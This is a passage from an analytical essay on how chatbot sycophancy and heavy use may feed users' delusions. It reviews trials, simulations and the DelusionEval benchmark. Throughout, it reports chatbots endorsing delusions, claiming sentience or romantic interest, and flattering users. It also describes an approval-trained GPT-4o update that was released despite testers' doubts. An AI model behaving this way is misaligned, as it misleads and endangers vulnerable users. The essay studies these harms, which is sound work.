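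"Dose" can also mean the strength of the product, as with beer and whisky, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example through humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. They made five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this direction.

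However the dose is measured, a chatbot user can keep raising it as the effect takes hold. Suppose 100 people each use a chatbot for an hour a day, and after ten days five of them become manic for reasons unrelated to the chatbot and start using it for six hours a day. After four weeks, those five have each spent 118 hours on it, and the others have each spent 28. A researcher who looked only at the totals would find that the five heaviest users had all become manic, and could wrongly conclude that heavy use caused the mania. Assigning the amount of use at random would avoid this mistake.

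### The MIT and OpenAI studies

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) announced two studies that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one of them, a randomised trial, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

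The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal conversations (about what they felt grateful for, for example), non-personal ones or open-ended ones. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum.

| Factor | Who decided it | Main association |
|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | Slightly less loneliness and dependence at equal time spent |
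| Personal instead of open-ended topics | Researchers, at random | Slightly more loneliness and less dependence at equal time spent |
| Minutes per day | The participant | More time went with more loneliness and dependence, and less contact with people |

The finding about time is the closest to a dose effect, but it is only a correlation. Time spent using ChatGPT had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socialising, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. People who socialised less at the start also went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so part of the difference in socialising between heavier and lighter users was there before the trial.

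Even the results for voice are less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because they compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot. The assignment affected how long people used it, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day by text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Someone who used text for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, whereas six minutes was typical for the engaging voice. If keen users are more likely to become dependent, comparing people with equal use will make voice look safer than it is.

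Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so a general fall in loneliness over the four weeks could have come from the season or the holidays. Participants also used it lightly. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the trial. Allan Brooks, the man with the formula, spent about 300 hours in three weeks, more than 20 times as long. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effects of use as heavy as his.

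The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than three million real conversations for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. It focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. The heavy users showed more emotional signs on every measure, but most of the group, which numbered about 6,000, rarely or never triggered most classifiers. For a small number, a given sign appeared in more than half of their conversations, which an average over all users would hide.

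Together, the two studies show that ordinary usage data can mislead. In a sample of almost 400,000 conversations on the platform, most emotional signs were between three and ten times as common in voice as in text. When the researchers assigned voice at random in the trial, they found no clear increase. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional connection tend to choose voice. Such people may also choose to spend long hours with the chatbot.

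### Taking the chatbot away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised the amount of use. The researchers recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They paid half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

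Over the two weeks, loneliness fell more in the long-break group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. People in that group also saw others in person more often, and some said they asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Their general well-being and emotional state did not clearly change. Two weeks after the break, they were still less lonely than the other participants.

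This is better evidence than the MIT correlation for the claim that chatbot use can make people lonelier. But the participants knew which group they were in, and some may have made an effort to see friends because they were in a study about giving up AI. The study also included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which may have excluded those most attached to their chatbot.

The trial gives little support to a simple dose effect. If each hour with a chatbot adds some loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern for daily time, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. Perhaps years of turning first to ChatGPT change a person's habits more than a few extra minutes a day do. However, participants estimated their own daily time, and errors in those estimates could hide a real pattern.

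*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

These trials suggest that the amount of use has at most a small effect on how lonely an average person feels. None of them measured delusions, and they cannot show how 14 hours of use a day affects someone who has stopped sleeping.

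### How training produces flattery

A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a false statement, endorse what the user did in a quarrel, support the user's politics or accept the doubtful framing of a question. Researchers have measured all of these as sycophancy, so a chatbot that scores well on one test may do badly on another.

Training on people's approval can produce it. Companies commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices as scores, and the company then adjusts the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Suppose people choose a reply that agrees with a mistaken user 55% of the time, and one that corrects the user 45% of the time. In the standard method, the difference in score is the logarithm of the odds:

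ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2

Training can turn a slight preference for agreeable replies among the people giving feedback into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by exp(0.2/β), where β controls how closely the chatbot has to stay to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before training, it ends up agreeing 88% of the time.

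People also tend to give this feedback after a short conversation, when warmth is most appealing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions of the model every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

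Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, talking to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict made people less willing to repair it. These people also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval has little reason to notice the problem.

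Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable people. Their results show that the effect extends well beyond patients and people inexperienced with technology. But an average effect across a broad sample doesn't show that everyone is equally affected. Refusing to apologise to a flatmate is also a much milder effect than believing that one has broken the internet's encryption.

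Training a chatbot on users' approval can be dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, then withdrew it within days after users complained. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

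For those few days, the company had in effect changed the drug for hundreds of millions of people while their histories and surroundings stayed the same. This would have been a useful natural experiment if the update had lasted longer, since a delusional spiral can take weeks to develop. Brooks's conversations took place in May, after the update was withdrawn, so going back to the earlier version did not make ChatGPT safe for him.

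### What flattery does over several weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group became less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though both groups spent about as much time with other people.

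The same trial provides evidence against the idea that an agreeable chatbot steadily inflates everyone's opinion of themselves. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no less intellectually humble than those who used the neutral one, and no more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. But the researchers wiped the conversation history after each session, and participants discussed careers and relationships rather than new theories of physics.

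Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring an unusual belief. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale of belief that AI really is conscious. A single conversation had no clear effect on this belief. The warmer versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, but didn't improve or worsen their mental health. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

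More warmth did not always increase attachment. Most effects were strongest with the moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest, which some people may have found false or unsettling. A company could therefore increase attachment by making its chatbot slightly less warm, if the chatbot had been warmer than the level at which the effects peaked. The researchers estimated, however, that the typical 2025 model was less warm than that, and that newer models were becoming warmer each year.

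### The same conversations with different models

Comparing the users of two chatbots is difficult because different people choose them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the same real conversations to many models. It used 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who had been harmed. After each user message, the model under test received the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, then classified whether the reply showed a given behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The test never added these replies to the conversation, so every model received the same messages.

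The researchers tested 16 behaviours, using different excerpts for each. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85% | 91% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62% | 72% | 37% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 37% | 50% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32% | 59% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12% | 31% | 47% |
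| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1% | 21% | 70% |

Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about fifty times as often as GPT-5.4 in reply to the same people. GPT-4o endorsed them twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, so newer models were not always better. Models also did not have to be cold to avoid endorsing delusions, since GPT-5.4 still praised or affirmed the user in 62% of its replies to the excerpts chosen to test that.

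Comparing the newer models with the "original" row makes them look better than they are. The researchers picked excerpts in which the behaviour had occurred, so almost any second attempt would show less of it. Most of the original replies whose model is known came from GPT-4o, yet its rate of endorsing delusions fell from 85% to 37% on the rerun. The rerun also lacked the memory and hidden instructions that ChatGPT may have had at the time. Comparisons between models are fairer, though GPT-5.1, as the judge, might favour replies in the style of its own model family. The judging method agreed with human raters about 78% of the time.

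Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. When the researchers added another 350 earlier messages to the start of the excerpts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. This is a kind of dose effect with no parallel in pharmacology, because LSD remains the same molecule throughout a trip. A chatbot can behave differently at message 370 than at message 20, and short safety tests would miss the change.

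DelusionEval measures how chatbots reply, which is not a direct measure of harm to users. A model that endorses half as many delusions may not lead to half as many breakdowns, because a determined user can ask again until the answer changes. Ms. A relapsed while using GPT-5, which had given her little encouragement.

### Break reminders

In August 2025, OpenAI began asking users during long ChatGPT sessions whether it was a good time for a break. Users can dismiss the message and carry on. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a human.

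A reminder is a much weaker measure than the enforced break that Zhao and colleagues tested, and it is unclear whether even that break changed people's later habits. Two weeks after it ended, people in the long-break group reported using AI less than the others did, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly. A reminder that people can dismiss in a second is unlikely to do more.

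Reminders probably work best for people who have lost track of time and would be glad to stop. Brooks believed he had to warn governments about a threat to the internet, so a pop-up probably wouldn't have stopped him. Someone who does take a break can also return to the same conversation, with all the earlier messages still in place. If long histories make chatbots behave worse, starting a new conversation may help more than taking a break. A company could test this by randomly offering some users a break and others a new conversation, then measuring what the chatbot endorses afterwards.

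### Does the comparison blame the user?

The vocabulary of set and setting can make harm sound like the user's fault. Advice to psychedelic users is mostly about what they should do, such as prepare, choose a good day and bring a friend. That is reasonable for LSD, because nobody can change how the drug itself acts. For chatbots, the same approach would mean advising people not to talk to ChatGPT when they are tired, lonely or grieving, which doesn't explain why ChatGPT told a sleepless woman that she was "at the edge of something". A company sued over a user's delusions would have an interest in an account that starts with his psychiatric history.

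Zinberg's version of the model partly answers this objection, since it puts the drug first. A complete account of chatbot harm must include how the product behaves and why its maker built it that way. Saying that a trait makes harm more likely also doesn't mean blaming the person who has it. Courts in many countries hold that someone who negligently injures an unusually fragile person is liable for the whole injury. OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users may be psychotic or manic each week, so it cannot treat such users as unforeseeable.

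But naming the chatbot as the drug is not enough if researchers then study only differences between users. Some invented figures show why. They give the number of cases that each of two chatbots adds per 100,000 users, assuming that a fifth of users have a psychiatric history.

| | Sceptical chatbot | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric history | 2 | 20 |
| Psychiatric history | 6 | 60 |

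If everybody uses the agreeable chatbot, it adds 28 cases per 100,000. A study of its users would find that a history triples the risk, but it could not measure the effect of the design, because every user has the same one. Switching everyone to the sceptical version would prevent 90% of the cases without excluding anyone, compared with 43% if everyone with a history were kept away from the chatbot.

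In that case, set and setting would still help explain which users come to harm, but the number of people harmed would depend mainly on the company. Screening and advice to users would matter less than testing models before release. The number of new cases would also rise and fall as companies changed their models, even if users stayed the same, whereas it would stay fairly steady if differences between users mattered more.

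Nobody yet knows which of these is closer to the truth. Models differ greatly in what they write to the same vulnerable people, but in trials with mostly healthy people, changing the chatbot's manner has had only small effects. These findings are compatible, since an agreeable chatbot could strongly affect a few people while having little effect on most. A randomised trial of agreeable and sceptical chatbots could help to settle this if it compared the difference in outcomes between the chatbots with the difference between people with and without a psychiatric history.

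## How user and chatbot shape each other's replies

A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has written, so in Zinberg's terms the set helps to determine the drug. In a trial of agreeable and sceptical chatbots, everyone in the agreeable group would use the same product but get different replies. Someone planning a holiday would get praise for the itinerary, while someone who suspected the neighbours of spying might get help interpreting the neighbours' behaviour. LSD may affect a frightened person more than a calm one, but it does not adapt to what that person believes.

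In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Hamilton Morrin similarly contrasts chatbots with the radios and satellites in older delusions.

### The feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, give the fullest account of how this could lead to delusions. "Folie à deux" is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their main example, a worker whose team has gone to lunch without them wonders whether it was deliberate. The loop might then run as follows:

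1. The worker tells the chatbot about the suspicion.
2. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, replies that the suspicion is reasonable and perhaps suggests a motive.
3. That reply becomes part of the conversation history, and perhaps of the chatbot's memory.
4. The worker, now a little surer, reports that a colleague avoided eye contact. The model now has a record of two parties discussing a plot, and it continues in the same vein.

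Both the user and the chatbot contribute to the feedback loop. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already think, and chatbots adopt whatever role the conversation suggests. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be more dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence. The loop can also reinforce a user's doubts, because chatbots often back down too readily when challenged. ChatGPT did so when Allan Brooks, the man with the formula, finally confronted it.

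To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play the user and another play the chatbot in 300 short conversations. The chatbot's paranoia in one message predicted the user's paranoia in the next (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.45). But the researchers had assigned the chatbot characters, some of which reinforced paranoia. Because a language model also played the user, the result is weak evidence of how real people respond. Dohnány and colleagues call many parts of their account speculative.

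### What the chat logs show

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs of real spirals from 19 harmed users. They wrote 28 codes for things a message might do, such as endorse a delusion or express romantic interest, and had a language model apply them to all 391,562 messages.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, or more than 70% when each participant is given equal weight. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. They often rephrased and extended what the user had said, and added that the implications were enormous. This kind of reply is the second step of the loop.

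Romance followed a similar pattern. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. One participant started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

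All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, but many unharmed users may do the same, so this does not show that people who do it are especially vulnerable. The conversations in which the researchers observed this may also have caused it. The researchers had no official diagnoses, and only four participants gave details such as age and gender. Even if 10 of the 19 turned out to have an earlier diagnosis, the true share among harmed users could be anywhere from about 29% to 76%. The large number of messages does not narrow this range, because they come from only 19 people.

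The logs are more useful for studying how a spiral develops. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used them to test whether the user and chatbot influence each other. In its statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so, and this effect fades over time. The model fitted the logs much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user.

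| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life, in messages | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's own earlier replies did more to keep the delusion going. Sycophancy is therefore only part of the problem. A chatbot may also stick to a false story because it has already told it, which would help explain why Gemini rejected Brooks's formula only in a new conversation.

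This still does not prove cause and effect. A sleepless night could make the user's messages more delusional for hours, and the chatbot's replies would follow, so each would predict the other even if the replies did the user no harm. *DelusionEval* provides firmer evidence about how the conversation affects the chatbot, because Moore and colleagues controlled how much of the old conversation a model received. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already given such replies.

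### When agreement looks like evidence

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his equation is a real discovery. He describes it to a chatbot five times, it affirms the idea each time, and he treats each affirmation as doubling the odds. The standard rule for updating a belief, Bayes' rule, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the idea is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

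| Stage | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| After five affirmations | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| After two outside objections | 2 to 9 | 18% |

Doubling the odds would be correct if the chatbot were twice as likely to affirm a true idea as a false one. But a chatbot that always agrees is equally likely to affirm either, so the ratio of those likelihoods is 1, and the man should still be at 10% however many times it agrees.

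The two objections in the last row each divide the odds by four. That would be the right factor if each critic rejected 80% of bad ideas and 20% of good ones, and the second had not simply copied the first. The objections bring the man's confidence most of the way back to where it started, but if he had ignored the chatbot, they would have lowered it from 10% to 0.7%.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that if a chatbot generates examples from the user's own guess, the average belief across many users does not move towards the truth, but each user grows more certain of their first guess.

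In one experiment, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers were even. A chatbot then gave them more sequences. Someone who guesses "the numbers go up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the true rule. When the sequences were unrelated to people's guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the standard GPT-5.1. The standard chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The puzzle took only about five minutes, but the results show that a chatbot can make people more confident without telling them anything false.

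### Can a perfect reasoner spiral?

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which Moore and colleagues cite, takes this further with a simulation. The simulated user starts out thinking a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, has a 50% chance of being true. In each round, she says the claim is true or false, with the chance of each matching her current belief. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, making something up if necessary.

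The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule without arithmetic errors, but she assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). To go from 50% to 99% confidence in the false answer, she needs 12 more replies for it than against it.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users became 99% sure of the false answer with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered them. A chatbot that made up random evidence regardless of the user's opinion did less damage than a sycophantic one, which supports the idea that the feedback between user and chatbot matters as well as the falsehoods.

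So an ideal reasoner can spiral if she is wrong about her source. The researchers then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them and tried to work out how often it did. Far fewer of these users spiralled, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the rate fell because constant flattery is easier to detect.

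Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth also helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to report. For wary users, a flattering chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of bias.

The simulation shows that people can spiral without being stupid or mentally ill. But it can't be used to estimate how often real people do, because the researchers chose the numbers that went into it and the simulated users have no friends, books or second chatbot to consult.

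### Evidence that the loop is not automatic

Sycophantic advice brought people who disagreed closer together in one experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. It offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet those who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

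A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still did not drive people further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even slanted advice contained useful information and that people discounted some of the flattery. That would explain the difference from the number puzzle, where the chatbot's examples often contained no new information.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that any agreeable chatbot makes everyone more extreme. But the chats were brief and were about ordinary decisions, so we can infer little from it about a spiral like Brooks's.

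### Three factors in one conversation

A psychedelic researcher can record the dose, the volunteer's mood and the room before the session, then ask how much each affected the outcome. In a long chatbot conversation, the equivalent factors change one another. The chatbot can alter the setting, as ChatGPT did when it advised Eugene Torres to see fewer people.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a chatbot's replies depend on the user. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with one of six aims, such as seeking validation or emotional closeness. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, users with simulated psychosis or mania received the most worrying replies, which also worsened fastest. Simulated healthy users with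 the same aims received safer replies.

GPT-5's behaviour varied with the kind of user, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe with nearly all of them, averaging 1.02 on a scale of concern from 1 to 10. A company may therefore be able to weaken the loop considerably by changing its chatbot. Replacing the first seriously worrying reply with a calmer one had a smaller effect, making the next five replies only about 0.4 points safer. All these scores are for replies to simulated users who were trying to provoke the chatbots, and they don't measure harm to real people.

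The loop also makes risk harder to estimate. Suppose people who are becoming manic write grandiose messages, get flattering replies and become worse as a result. A researcher who compared manic and healthy users at the same level of flattery would leave out the harm that mania causes by drawing flattering replies, and so would underestimate the risk to manic users.

This does not rule out a randomised trial, because drug, set and setting are still distinct before the first message, even if they can no longer be separated a week later.

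### Feedback in a psychedelic session

One could object that psychedelic sessions contain feedback too. Someone whose heart is racing can become convinced that they are dying, which makes their heart race faster. A volunteer's panic may unsettle an inexperienced guide, whose worried face then makes the panic worse. At the placebo party that Olson and colleagues staged, students could take their cue from the actors.

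This point has some merit, because set and setting were never fully separate in psychedelic research. The experts in the Delphi study put the overlap between them at about half. But studies of what predicts bad trips mostly use questionnaires from before and after the session, so they cannot show how often fear makes itself worse in this way.

A good guide also tries to dampen the feedback. In 6AM Group's *People Are Using AI Chatbots to Guide Their Psychedelic Trips*, the neuroscientist Manesh Girn stresses "co-regulation", in which one person helps calm another's nervous system, and warns that most chatbots cannot do this. A guide who says little adds few ideas to the volunteer's own, whereas a chatbot can reply to every message with several paragraphs of new ones.

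The drug is not part of the feedback loop and wears off no matter what people say to one another. A closer match for a delusional spiral would be a group that takes ayahuasca together, agrees on what the visions meant and keeps meeting for months to discuss them. Their conversations, too, could sustain a belief long after the drug had worn off.

### Small differences and luck

The loop between user and chatbot could make users' traits matter less, by drawing in people with no particular vulnerability, or more, by magnifying small differences between them. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which either can happen. The strength of the loop is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. In the simplest version, any leaning towards a false belief fades if this product is below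 a threshold. At twice the threshold, even a tiny leaning grows until the user is about 90% sure of the belief. Because the two factors are multiplied, the loop's strength can't be divided into one share due to the chatbot and another due to the user.

In the model, which has not been fitted to real users, strong enough outside evidence can reverse the belief. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) adds outsiders who move people back towards the truth. If the outsiders start out deceived, a few who realise their mistake quickly help more than a larger number who realise it slowly.

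The simulation by Chandra and colleagues can show how much the starting point matters. Applying its rules to a chatbot that always flatters, and a user who trusts it, gives these results:

| Initial belief in the false answer | Chance of ending up sure of it |
|---|---|
| 10% | Less than 0.1% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 74% |

The gap between simulated users who start at 40% and 60% grows from 20 percentage points to 48. Those who start at 10% are almost completely safe, because the simulated users state an opinion in proportion to how strongly they believe it. At 10%, they mostly state the opposite opinion, and the chatbot flatters that instead. The man with the equation lacked this protection because he raised his idea five times in a row even though he thought it unlikely.

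Someone who is grieving or has not slept may ask a chatbot about an unlikely idea all night because they cannot stop thinking about it. Preoccupation may therefore matter more to set than gullibility does, although no study of chatbot users has compared the two.

In the 50% row, identical users talk to the same chatbot, but half end up deluded and half sure of the truth, depending on which opinion they happened to voice in the first few rounds. If many real spirals began this way, any theory of who is vulnerable would have trouble explaining them. Researchers could measure set and setting perfectly and still find little difference between people who were harmed and people who were not.

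Tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues give some reason to doubt that luck matters so much. The researchers ran every combination of user and chatbot three times, and about three-quarters of the variation in scores was between combinations rather than between repeats of the same one. But those conversations lasted ten turns at most, which leaves little time for the effects of an early accident to build up, and some of the real spirals ran to tens of thousands of messages.
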